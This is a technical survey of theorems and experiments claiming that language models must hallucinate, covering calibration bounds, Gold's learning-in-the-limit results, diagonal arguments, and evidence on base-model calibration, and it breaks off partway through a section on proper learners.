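# Learning-theoretic arguments that language models must hallucinate

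## The question and the concepts it needs

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers have offered many explanations for such errors, including false or outdated training text. Between 2023 and 2025, several groups of theorists looked for a cause that would remain if every such fault were gone. They proved theorems to the effect that a well-trained model must produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains none.

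### Models that never err

A proof that language models must err has to require more of a model than freedom from error, because a model that never errs is easy to build. It could answer "I don't know" to everything, or pick a document at random from an error-free training set and repeat it word for word. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) describes a model whose only output is "I am a language model". The added requirement must be one that these useless models fail to meet.

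Each theorem adds one of three requirements. Calibration means that the probabilities a model gives to groups of statements match how often those statements occur in the source of its training data. Success at density estimation means that the model's whole probability distribution is close to the distribution that produced the training text. Breadth means that the model can produce every valid string it has not yet seen, or at least a stated fraction of them.

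Kalai and colleagues note that a model that matched the source distribution exactly would also make no errors and would meet all three demands, but finding that model would take too much data. So the theorems must be about which models a learner can find from a limited sample, not which models exist. Besides its demand on the model, each proof needs some reason why the sample lacks the information the learner needs.

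### The birthday world

An invented register of 1,000 people, adapted from the birthday examples of Kalai and colleagues, illustrates the concepts. For each person there are 365 possible statements of the form "Mia's birthday is 1 April" (ignoring leap days), of which one is true and 364 are false. The language, written K, is the set of all valid strings, here the true statements. K therefore has 1,000 members, and another 364,000 plausible strings lie outside it. A model that chose a person and a date at random would hallucinate 99.7 per cent of the time.

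The world has two versions. In the arbitrary version, the dates follow no pattern, so a learner who has read the birthdays of 999 people has learned nothing about the thousandth. In the rule version, the register is endless and the people on it are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Person *n* has a birthday on day *an* + *b* of the year, returning to 1 January after day 365, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers the learner does not know. The learner can work out everyone's birthday from those of two neighbours, such as persons 7 and 8, because the gap between their birthdays gives *a* and either date then gives *b*.

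In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, from systematic ones, such as 572 < 120523. They see no statistical reason why a model should hallucinate on systematic facts.

### Probability and support

In all of this work a language model is a probability distribution over strings: it gives each string a number, the numbers add up to one, and generating text means drawing a string according to those numbers. Actual models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and some researchers have blamed hallucination on that habit. Kalai and Vempala answer that, statistically, nothing hangs on it. The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before,

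$$D(t_1 \dots t_m) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} D(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1}),$$

so any distribution over documents is also a next-token predictor, and the reverse. The equivalence ignores computing cost, and a particular architecture can add errors of its own.

The support of a model is the set of strings to which it gives probability above zero. Support is easily confused with the probability that the model gives to a set of strings, but the number of false strings in the support does not determine how often the model outputs one. Suppose that a model of the 1,000-person birthday world gives each of the 364,000 false statements a probability of one in a trillion. Its support contains every false statement, but only about one in 2.7 million of its outputs will be false. A model whose support is just one true string and one false string, each with probability one half, will hallucinate in half of its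 outputs.

"The model must hallucinate" can therefore mean either that the support contains at least one invalid string, in which case the model lacks what this literature calls consistency, or that the hallucination rate, the probability that one sampled output is invalid, is at least some stated number. Kalai and Vempala observe that the first, weaker claim is trivial for any model that gives every string some probability, as language models commonly do, and that hallucinations will still be rare if the total probability of invalid strings is small. Their own theorem is about the rate, whereas the theorems about breadth are about support, so a model fails under them if it gives even one false string a probability of one in a trillion.

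Density estimation links the two ideas. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, pushes the model's distribution $\hat p$ towards the source distribution $p$ by making a quantity called the KL divergence small:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat p) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{\hat p(x)}.$$

If the source can produce some string *x* and the model gives it probability zero, the fraction inside the logarithm is infinite, and so is the divergence. This happens with a model that only repeats its training set, because it gives probability zero to every true statement it has not seen. Kalavasis and colleagues use this to motivate their definition of breadth. They also point out that the divergence in the opposite direction is infinite when the model can produce a string that the source cannot, which is a failure of consistency. Breadth and consistency are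 thus a simplified form of density estimation that considers only which probabilities are zero, not their size.

### Learning from valid examples only

The theorists assume error-free training text because they are proving lower bounds. Kalai and colleagues make the reasoning explicit: if a model must err at some rate after learning from perfect text, one may expect it to err at least as often after learning from the web.

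Clean data contains only strings that belong to K, so the learner never sees a negative example, which is a string labeled as invalid. It also gets no feedback on its own outputs and cannot ask whether a given string is in K. This hardly matters in the birthday world, because a learner who knows that everybody has exactly one birthday can rule out 364 false statements for each true one it reads. In most languages the learner cannot do this, because one sentence being grammatical does not make any other sentence ungrammatical.

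### Identification in the limit

The classic results on what can be learned from valid examples are much older than language models. In 1967 E. Mark Gold, who wanted a precise model of the ability to speak a language, described learning as a game. An adversary picks a language K from a collection of candidates that the learner knows. It then shows the strings of K one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses a candidate. The learner identifies K in the limit if, from some finite point on, its guess is correct and never changes. The collection is identifiable if a single learner can do this for every language in it, whatever order the adversary chooses.

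The game has no deadline, and nobody tells the learner when it has succeeded. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates this with two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. The right policy is to guess "even" until a string of odd length appears, then switch permanently to "all strings". This policy always ends on the correct answer, but no finite number of even-length strings can prove that "even" is correct.

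Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, begin with the collection of all finite languages, which a learner can identify by always guessing that the language consists of exactly the strings seen so far. Once every string in the language has appeared, the guess is right and stays right. Gold's best-known theorem shows that if the collection also includes even one infinite language, no method can identify every language in it.

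*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains the proof. The infinite language L∞ is the union of a chain of finite languages L1, L2, L3 and so on, each contained in the next. The adversary shows the learner all the strings of L1 and repeats them until the learner guesses L1. It then adds the remaining strings of L2 and waits for the guess L2, and so on up the chain. If at some stage the learner never guesses Ln, the adversary repeats the strings of Ln forever, and the learner fails on Ln. If the learner guesses each language in turn, it changes its mind infinitely often while seeing every string of L∞, so it fails on L∞.

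The main difficulty is that the learner's evidence cannot expose a guess that is too large. If a guess contains all of K and more, every string the learner sees will be consistent with it, whereas a guess that is too small will eventually be contradicted by a string outside it. When all the candidate languages are finite, the learner can avoid this problem by guessing small. But if L∞ is also a candidate, the learner must at some point switch from a finite guess to L∞, even though all the strings it has seen by then still fit a finite language.

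Regular languages (those that a finite automaton can recognise) and context-free languages both include all the finite languages and some infinite ones, so by the theorem neither family is learnable. Johnson stresses, against several earlier commentators, that the difficulty does not lie in the complexity of any one language. An infinite collection in which no two languages share a string is trivially learnable, however complex its members, because the first example identifies the language. The theorem also applies to every rule for turning examples into guesses, whatever the rule's memory or bias.

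Johnson nonetheless doubts that it tells us much about children, because the learner has to succeed on every possible order of examples, including perverse ones that no child meets. The same doubt might apply to language models, since no adversary arranges their training text. Drawing the examples at random only partly addresses this doubt. Kalavasis and colleagues cite a 1988 result by Dana Angluin: if a collection is not identifiable in Gold's game, then for any learner there is some distribution over the target language from which independent draws will make it fail with probability at least one third. This is still a worst-case result, but over distributions rather than orders of examples.

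Angluin showed in 1980 exactly which collections are identifiable. Each language in the collection must have a tell-tale, a finite set of its strings that is not fully contained in any candidate strictly inside the language. The learner also needs a procedure for listing the tell-tale's strings. Once the whole tell-tale has appeared, the learner can guess that language without risk of guessing too large, because every candidate strictly inside it lacks a string that has already appeared.

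Velegkas's *Trade-Offs Between Hallucinations and Mode Collapse in Language Generation* gives an example of a collection that fails the condition even though all its members are infinite. The candidates are the set of all integers and, for each *i*, the set of integers from −*i* upwards. Any finite set of integers has a smallest member, so some candidate of the form "−*i* upwards" contains the whole finite set but leaves out some integers. The set of all integers therefore has no tell-tale.

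The rule version of the birthday world passes Angluin's test. Any two different rules give at least one person different birthdays, so no candidate language contains another, and the learner can reject a wrong rule at the first person whose birthday it gets wrong. The difficulty returns if the learner does not know where the register ends. For example, the register might stop at person 40, making any statement about person 41 false, or it might go on forever. The candidates then form Gold's chain, with the endless register containing all the others.

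Negative examples remove the obstacle. Gold showed that if the adversary shows every string, correctly labeled as valid or invalid, a learner can identify any language on a countable list (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), provided it can check which strings belong to which candidate. The learner guesses the first candidate on the list that fits all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of K disagrees with K about some string, and the label for that string arrives after finitely many steps and rules out that candidate.

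Identifying a language is harder than generating valid strings from it, and a language model only has to do the latter. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable list of candidate languages. Kalavasis and colleagues then showed that also requiring breadth brings back most of the difficulty that Gold and Angluin found in identification.

### Calibration and the Good–Turing estimate

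The earliest of the recent arguments, that of Kalai and Vempala, uses none of this. Its two tools come from statistics.

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Kalai and Vempala credit it to the statistician A. P. Dawid, who in 1982 described a forecaster as calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A forecaster who is always certain and always right is calibrated. A forecaster who lives where it rains on 110 days a year and announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is also calibrated, even though those forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Calibration requires only that stated probabilities match how often events happen on average, which takes very little skill. This makes a theorem about calibrated models stronger, because it applies to poor models as well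 as good ones. Kalai and Vempala extend the idea from forecasts to the statements a model generates.

Their other tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next observation will be something never observed before. Suppose a training text contains ten birthday statements, all true. Ana's birthday appears four times, Ben's three times, and Chloe's, Dev's and Emil's once each. The missing mass here is the probability that the next true statement from the same source will be about a sixth person. Counting past frequencies would put it at zero, which is plainly too low. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of observations that occur exactly once, which here is three out of ten, or 30 per cent.

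To see why, we can set aside each of the ten statements in turn and ask whether it would be new to someone who had read the other nine. None of Ana's four or Ben's three would be new, but Chloe's, Dev's and Emil's would. So the held-out statement is new in three cases out of ten, and the next statement to arrive is in much the same position as a held-out one. The calculation does not require knowing how many people are on the register.

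When the observations are facts in a training set, Kalai and Vempala call this fraction the monofact estimate. For any source whose observations are independent draws, the estimate's error is, with high probability, of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for *n* observations, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is too loose to be useful with ten statements, but with a million it is about a tenth of a percentage point. In the arbitrary birthday world, one can therefore estimate from the training text alone how often later statements from the source will contain a birthday that nobody could have worked out from that text.

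## Calibrated models must state falsehoods about arbitrary facts (2023)

Kalai and Vempala used the missing mass to derive a lower bound on errors. Suppose 30 per cent of the next birthday statements from a source would concern people absent from the training text. A calibrated model must then produce statements absent from that text about 30 per cent of the time. Nearly all of those statements will be false, because the model cannot infer the missing dates from the text.

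The underlying conflict is between predicting text and generating it. Kalai and Vempala's running example is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Phone software that predicts the next word should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write such sentences. But if the same software generates a whole sentence of this kind on its own, the sentence will almost certainly be false.

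### Documents, factoids and possible worlds

In the theorem's simplified setting, each document contains at most one factoid, an arbitrary, plausible piece of information that may be true or false. Many documents can express the same factoid. Let *Y* be the finite set of all factoids, *p*(*y*) the probability that a document from the source expresses factoid *y*, and *g*(*y*) the probability that a document generated by the model does. The facts *F* are the factoids the source can produce, plus an empty factoid for documents that state none. The rest of *Y* is the set of hallucinations *H*, so the hallucination rate is *g*(*H*).

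Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation* that a statement is true in this framework only if it appears in the source. If the source is Wikipedia, a model hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia.

The training set consists of *n* documents drawn independently from the source, so all its factoids are facts. The model then generates documents without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala note that starting every document with the same text, such as "Document:", would change nothing.

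The theorem assumes that the world is drawn at random from a probability distribution over possible worlds. For any fixed world, some model generates exactly its truths, and a learner could output that model by luck, so a theorem about one fixed world would fail. The world drawn determines the source, and the training documents are sampled from that source. In the example of arbitrary birthdays, each person's birthday would be a random date. The learner may be given the distribution over worlds, but its only information about which world was drawn is the training documents, and many worlds fit them.

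### Calibration over statements

To check a model's calibration, one sorts the factoids into level sets, which are groups of factoids to which the model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in each level set, this probability equals the average probability that the source gives them.

Suppose a model gives probability 0.01 to each of 50 factoids and divides the remaining half of its probability equally among a million others. It is calibrated if the source produces one of the 50 half of the time and one of the million the other half, however the source divides its probability within each group. The model would still be calibrated if 20 of the 50 were false and the source never produced them. A model that gave every factoid in *Y* the same probability would also be calibrated, although almost everything it stated would be false.

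Kalai and Vempala measure miscalibration by averaging the source's probabilities within each group *B* and comparing the result with the model:

$$\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)=\frac12\sum_{B}\sum_{y\in B}\left|\frac{p(B)}{|B|}-g(y)\right|.$$

Miscalibration is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set. If the source produced one of the 50 factoids 70 per cent of the time instead of half, the miscalibration would be 0.2. A model that only repeats its training text has a miscalibration at least as large as the missing mass, so it can avoid error without contradicting the theorem.

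Real models rarely give two factoids exactly the same probability, and if each factoid were in its own group, only a perfect copy of the source would count as calibrated. The theorem therefore groups factoids with similar probabilities into bins, and it holds for any number of bins.

Earlier research on the calibration of language models looked at single tokens. Kalai and Vempala object that any fact can be worded in many ways, so calibrated probabilities for the next token reveal little about the facts. Their example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Trigram models are calibrated token by token, but most of their output is gibberish, so hallucination was never their main problem. Calibration over factoids, their alternative, may be intractable to measure because each factoid's probability is spread over many wordings.

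Requiring low training loss, another natural condition, does not force a model to hallucinate often. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs the word "yay" 99 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model, so it hallucinates in less than 1 per cent of its outputs. This model is badly miscalibrated, but its loss exceeds the ordinary model's by at most the logarithm of 100, or less than seven bits per document, which is small for a long document.

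### What makes a fact arbitrary

The theorem requires facts to be sparse among factoids. Kalai and Vempala write this as |*F*| ≤ *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>|*H*|, where *e*<sup>−*s*</sup> is an upper limit on the ratio of facts to falsehoods. They use an exponential because the number of false combinations grows quickly with the number of details in a statement.

The theorem also assumes that the training data give the learner no reason to favor one unseen factoid over another. Under "regular facts", every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true, given the training data. Under "regular probabilities", every unseen factoid also has the same expected frequency in the source. Some facts may still be far more common than others. For example, both conditions hold if the facts are chosen at random and then assigned very unequal frequencies in random order, because the learner cannot predict which unseen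 factoids are true or common.

Many realistic cases break perfect regularity. Once a document reports what someone ate for lunch on Tuesday, any claim that they ate something else is false, while any lunch is still possible for people not yet mentioned. A relaxed version of the theorem allows an unseen factoid to be up to *r* times as likely to be true, and up to *r* times as frequent, as the average one. The sparsity penalty in the bound then grows by a factor of *r*. Kalai and Vempala warn that *r* becomes prohibitively large if many people eat predictable lunches, and they expect models to hallucinate less about such people because a learner can pick up their habits.

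Without regular probabilities, the bound is much weaker, because the penalty grows in proportion to *n*, the size of the training set. The bound is then informative only if falsehoods outnumber facts by much more than *n*. Das and Srivastava later removed this dependence on *n* by working with innovation, the probability a model gives to statements absent from its training data.

### The bound and its constants

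For a sparse and regular world, any learning algorithm and any chosen failure probability δ, Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$g(H)\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the monofact rate. At 99 per cent confidence, δ is 0.01, so 3/δ is 300. The square root of 6 ln 600 is about 6.2, which they round up to 7. This gives the simpler version in their introduction:

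$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\text{monofact rate}-\text{miscalibration}-300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

Their explanation of this formula also mentions a "constant 60", which does not match the theorem. The correct figure is 300.

The bound holds separately for each type of fact, with slightly larger penalties, so the same model can have a high minimum hallucination rate for facts about lunches and no minimum for facts about capital cities.

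### Why the bound holds

The proof draws the documents first and then picks a world from among those that fit them, rather than picking a world and then drawing documents from it. Every combination of world and documents keeps the same probability. Because the model depends only on the documents, it is now fixed before the world is, so it cannot have adapted to facts that the documents do not reveal.

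Let *O* be the set of seen factoids and *U* the set of unseen ones, and suppose for now that the model is perfectly calibrated. Within each group, it spreads the source's probability evenly. If a group contains only unseen factoids, this leaves their total probability unchanged. If a group mixes seen and unseen factoids, some of the probability that the source gives to the unseen ones may pass to the seen ones. The loss is at most the number of seen factoids in the group times the average probability of its unseen ones:

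$$p(U\cap B)\,\frac{|O\cap B|}{|B|}\;\le\;|O\cap B|\,\frac{p(U\cap B)}{|U\cap B|}.$$

Regular probabilities imply that the expected probability of any unseen factoid is at most 1/|*U*|, so the expected loss over all groups is at most |*O*|/|*U*|. Because every seen factoid is a fact and every falsehood is unseen, |*O*|/|*U*| is at most |*F*|/|*H*|. The calibrated model therefore gives the unseen factoids at least about the missing mass, which is the probability the source gives them.

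Some unseen factoids are true, and the model may happen to state them. Because the model is fixed before the world is, its expected probability of doing so is a weighted average of the chances that each unseen factoid is true. Under regular facts, these chances all equal the expected number of unseen facts divided by |*U*|, which is again at most |*F*|/|*H*|. Almost all of the probability the model gives to unseen factoids therefore goes to false ones.

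If the model is not perfectly calibrated, the probability it gives to the unseen factoids can fall further, but by no more than its miscalibration, because miscalibration is a total variation distance, which bounds the difference in probability on every set. On average over the possible worlds, the hallucination rate is therefore at least the missing mass minus the miscalibration minus 2|*F*|/|*H*|.

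Kalai and Vempala use Markov's inequality to turn this average into a statement that holds with high probability. Under this inequality, a non-negative quantity is at least *k* times its average with probability at most 1/*k*. They allow this step to fail with probability 2δ/3, which multiplies the average shortfall by 3/(2δ) and produces the term 3*e*<sup>−*s*</sup>/δ. The remaining δ/3 covers the error in estimating the missing mass by the monofact rate, which produces the square root.

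### Lunches and birthdays

Kalai and Vempala apply the bound to factoids about who ate what, when, where and why. If half of such posts occur exactly once in the training data, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the statements it generates about meals.

If there are 1,000 foods and 1,000 restaurants, and the reasons are ignored, each person's lunch on a given day has a million possible descriptions, one of which is true. At 99 per cent confidence, the penalty for sparsity is 300/999,999, or 0.03 percentage points. With a million training documents, the last term is 0.7 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model therefore has a hallucination rate of at least 49 per cent.

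The result for birthdays is very different, because each person has only 364 false dates. The penalty is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, so the bound can be above zero only if more than 82 per cent of the training statements are monofacts. For a register of a million people whom the source mentions equally often, a million training statements would give a monofact rate of about 37 per cent. At 99 per cent confidence, the bound therefore allows a perfectly calibrated model never to hallucinate.

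Most of this weakness comes from Markov's inequality. In the same example, the average shortfall is at most 2/365, or about half a percentage point, so a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least 36 per cent of the time on average over the possible worlds. If 90 per cent confidence is enough, the penalty for sparsity falls from 82 to 8 percentage points, and the guaranteed rate is 28 per cent. (Birthdays are not perfectly regular, for the same reason as lunches. But if the source mentions everybody equally often, the inequality behind the bound applies to them directly and gives practically the same penalty.)

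Calibration alone does not require a hallucination rate much higher than the monofact rate. Kalai and Vempala show this by constructing a model that produces a random unseen factoid with probability equal to the monofact rate and a random fact from its training data the rest of the time. Its hallucination rate never exceeds the monofact rate, and with high probability its miscalibration is only of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The construction is neither efficient nor a good language model.

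### Facts the theorem exempts

Despite the title of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala write that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". A model can avoid the bound if it is not calibrated, and they suggest that training after pretraining has this effect in practice.

The theorem does not imply that calibrated models must make errors about facts that the training data repeats. Kalai and Vempala apply this to invented references to books and articles. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on CVs, institutional pages and several indexes. Few references should therefore be monofacts, apart from very recent ones. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references must have some other cause, such as a model's limited capacity to store everything in its training data. If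 limited capacity is the cause, looking references up in a database could help, even if the database were built from the training data alone.

Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts can appear only once even in a text the size of the web, because developers remove duplicates from training data and because, in many collections, a constant fraction of items occurs once however large the collection grows. Minutes of public meetings, for instance, may contain many unremarkable facts that appear nowhere else.

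Kalai and Vempala exempt both systematic facts, such as sums, and tasks based on a given document from their claim. They see no clear statistical argument for errors in summarising or translating a document, because a system could check its output against the original and discard the mistakes.

Kalai and Vempala concede that the minimum hallucination rate might be lower in the real world than in their model, partly because real documents contain many facts. Facts also overlap. If Alexa Wilkins ate at a restaurant last Tuesday, then she has eaten there at some time, which is a different factoid that may not appear in any document.

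### An experimental test

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experiments on the theorem in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with bigram models, which generate each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. The training data were film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the monofact rate from almost zero to 100 per cent by copying true records different numbers of times before sampling from them. They trained each model on 10,000 sampled records, used it to generate 10,000 new ones, and counted any generated record that was not in the set of true records as a hallucination.

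The hallucination rate rose almost linearly with the monofact rate, from about zero to about 50 per cent. The theorem predicts a rise, but on a simple reading it also predicts that a calibrated model trained entirely on monofacts should hallucinate nearly always. The bound can still hold, because miscalibration rose along with the monofact rate. Miao and Kearns also treated the bound as an equation, but the coefficients varied with the type and size of model and with the data, so they use it only as a guide to the direction of the effects.

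Bigram models are also a rather unusual test of the theorem. They err by splicing true records together, for example by giving one film the year of another in the same genre. These errors come partly from the model's short memory, whereas the theorem concerns errors that come from missing information. Miao and Kearns report that models with longer memory hallucinated less, but the relationship between the three quantities stayed the same.

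They then held the monofact rate fixed and deliberately made the models miscalibrated. After training a model, they counted some of its training records one extra time, which increased the probability of the sequences in those records. Upweighting 312 records, about 6 per cent of a training set of 5,000, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect was strongest when the monofact rate was high. Upweighting every record had no effect, since doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities unchanged.

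Miao and Kearns repeated the test by fine-tuning four small transformer models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies. Again, lower monofact rates went with fewer hallucinations. In one run with T5-small, 28 per cent of the training facts were monofacts. When they repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times each in the last third of training, the hallucination rate fell by about 40 per cent. The model's accuracy in completing prompts about the biographies stayed roughly level, while without the repetition it continued to improve slowly.

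In the GPT-2 models, however, the same late upweighting increased hallucination, and only upweighting at the start of training reduced it, by 8 to 10 per cent. This does not conflict with the theorem, which allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less but does not guarantee it, since a model can also become miscalibrated by favouring falsehoods. Miao and Kearns add that upweighting may make a model bring up the repeated facts too often.

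### Whether base models are calibrated over meanings

In these experiments, the researchers knew the source distribution, so they could calculate miscalibration exactly. Nobody knows the source distribution for a model trained on the web, so judging whether the theorem applies to it requires indirect evidence about calibration.

There is a theoretical reason to expect base models, which have only been pretrained, to be well calibrated. If a model gives too much total probability to the statements it rates above some threshold, scaling those probabilities down slightly would reduce the training loss. Kalai and colleagues infer that a model at a local minimum of the loss should not have this fault, provided it is flexible enough to make such an adjustment.

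Like Kalai and Vempala, they reprint a plot from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report as evidence. On a multiple-choice exam, the base model's probabilities for A, B, C and D closely matched how often each option was right. The plot is now old, and choosing among four given answers is very different from generating a statement.

Newer multiple-choice tests give similar results. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. The probabilities the base models gave to answers differed from how often such answers were right by an average of 4 to 10 percentage points, compared with 11 to 42 points for the chat versions. When the researchers asked the base models to state their confidence as a percentage, the gap grew to between 17 and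 52 points. This larger gap matters little for the theorem, which concerns how often a model produces a statement, whatever confidence it expresses in words.

The best evidence about calibration over meanings comes from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They put each question to a model 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. A model calibrated in this sense has the right answer in its largest group for 70 per cent of the questions where that group makes up 70 per cent of the answers.

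Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 calibration evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. One of the factual sets, SimpleQA, contains questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models, so the facts it tests are fairly similar to the rare facts in the theorem. When a calibrated model's most common answer to such a question makes up only 20 per cent of its answers, that answer will be wrong four times in five.

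Base models lost this calibration when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. They became underconfident: their most common answer was almost always right but made up too small a share of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted this kind of failure. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of its confidence in its most common answer would reduce the loss. They argue, without a full proof, that pretraining finds such adjustments only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it begins to write. It can do this for the capital of France, but usually not for a problem it has yet to work through. Arbitrary facts are more like the capital of France, because there is nothing to work out.

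These results make the theorem's premise plausible for short factual answers, but they do not measure the miscalibration term in the bound. Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration on the most common answer to a given question, after showing the model five examples, whereas the theorem concerns everything a model generates without a prompt. A model could be well calibrated on questions and still generate some kinds of fact far more or less often than they appear in its source.

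There is less evidence on calibration for long answers. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found that the probabilities models gave to multiple-choice answers were less well calibrated on mathematics and expert-level science than on factual recall. They also found that agreement among long answers to scientific questions was a calibrated measure of confidence, but they left base models out of that experiment because these models did not understand the task well enough.

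## Impossibility proofs that do not assume calibration (2024–2025)

Kalai and Vempala's bound gives no useful minimum hallucination rate for a badly calibrated model. Three later works drop the assumption of calibration. Two call hallucination "inevitable" in their titles and the other calls learning without it "impossible", but the three results concern different questions. One is whether a model ever gives a wrong answer, another is whether a learner can pick a truthful model, and a third is how likely a wrong answer is when the question is random.

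### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computable function, a program that takes any string as a question and returns one string as its answer after finitely many steps. The truth is another function, *f*, which gives the only correct answer to each question. The model trains on questions paired with their correct answers and enters a new state after each example. By the paper's definition, the model hallucinates if in every state it answers at least one question wrongly. To avoid hallucination, it must reach a state in which it answers all of the infinitely many questions correctly.

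Their proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which he devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts from any list of models that a program could generate. Xu and colleagues put all the training states of all these models into one sequence, *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and all possible questions into another, *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. They then draw up a table of every state's answer to every question. Here are its first rows and columns, with invented numbers as answers:

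| | *s*₀ | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₀ | **4** | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| *h*₁ | 4 | **2** | 1 | 9 |
| *h*₂ | 5 | 7 | **1** | 3 |
| *h*₃ | 4 | 7 | 6 | **3** |
| truth *f* | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The last row comes from adding one to each answer on the diagonal, so each state *h*ᵢ gives the wrong answer to question *s*ᵢ. Training on *f* does not prevent this, because the states are ordered so that the construction fixes all the examples a state was trained on before it chooses the answer that contradicts that state.

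One error per state might not matter much, so Xu and colleagues strengthen the construction. They make the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the states up to that point. The correct answer to *s*₃ can then be neither 3 nor 9. *h*₀ is wrong about every question, *h*₁ is wrong about every question from *s*₁ onwards, and so on. Each state is therefore right about at most finitely many questions.

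All existing language models run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Xu and colleagues note that a program can list all such models, so there is a single computable ground truth on which they all hallucinate. No program can list every computable model, so for the general case they apply the argument to each model separately, using a list of its training states. The ground truth then depends on the model.

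This dependence limits what the theorem shows, since every computable truth has a model that reproduces it perfectly, namely the program that computes it. Xu and colleagues also prove that for any list of computable truths that a program can generate, a single model can learn each truth on the list without error from finitely many examples. This is essentially Gold's result that a learner can succeed when it sees correct labels.

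Their conclusion that real models must hallucinate depends on the premise that this formal world is part of the real one. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that any model would fail in a world built to contradict it. He adds that many questions have more than one acceptable answer, and that real inputs have limited length, so a large enough training set could in theory contain them all.

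Xu and colleagues also looked for ordinary tasks that exceed the models' computing power, such as listing every string of length *n* made from two letters. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> such strings, so no polynomial-time program can list them for every *n*. Between December 2023 and May 2024, they gave this task to models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, and all of them failed at length seven or less. The theorem cannot explain these failures, because the full list at length seven has only 128 strings and a short program can produce it.

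The diagonal argument also does not show how often errors occur, because it has no probability distribution over questions. Xu and colleagues list measuring the risk of hallucination among their open problems. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) notes that the impossibility for systems forced to answer yes or no follows directly from classical results such as Turing's on the halting problem. Imamura also notes that worst-case theorems of this kind do not estimate hallucination rates.

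In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, a model has seen every comparison among the first 2*n* items of a ranking and must say which of the next two ranks higher. Whatever it answers, the ranking can continue the other way, because the training data contain no information about the new pair's order. This shows that the model can be wrong, but it doesn't give an error rate. If a coin toss settled the order of each new pair, any model forced to choose would be wrong half of the time, and each order would be an arbitrary fact of the kind Kalai and Vempala studied.

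### Two hypotheses and truthful data

Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, return to models that are probability distributions. A learner receives *n* independent examples from a source that produces only valid strings, and must choose a model $\hat p$. The learner succeeds if, for any small ε and δ, some sample size keeps the model's hallucination rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

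$$\Pr\big[\hat p(\text{outside } K)\ge\varepsilon\big]\le\delta.$$

A learner that copies its training examples meets this criterion. The impossibility theorem therefore applies only to proper learners, which must choose from a fixed collection of models called a hypothesis class, such as the set of all distributions that one neural network architecture can represent. Since every model in the class might be bad, Wu and colleagues compare the learner's choice with the best one available. They require the learner's hallucination rate to be at most ε above some constant multiple of the best model's rate.

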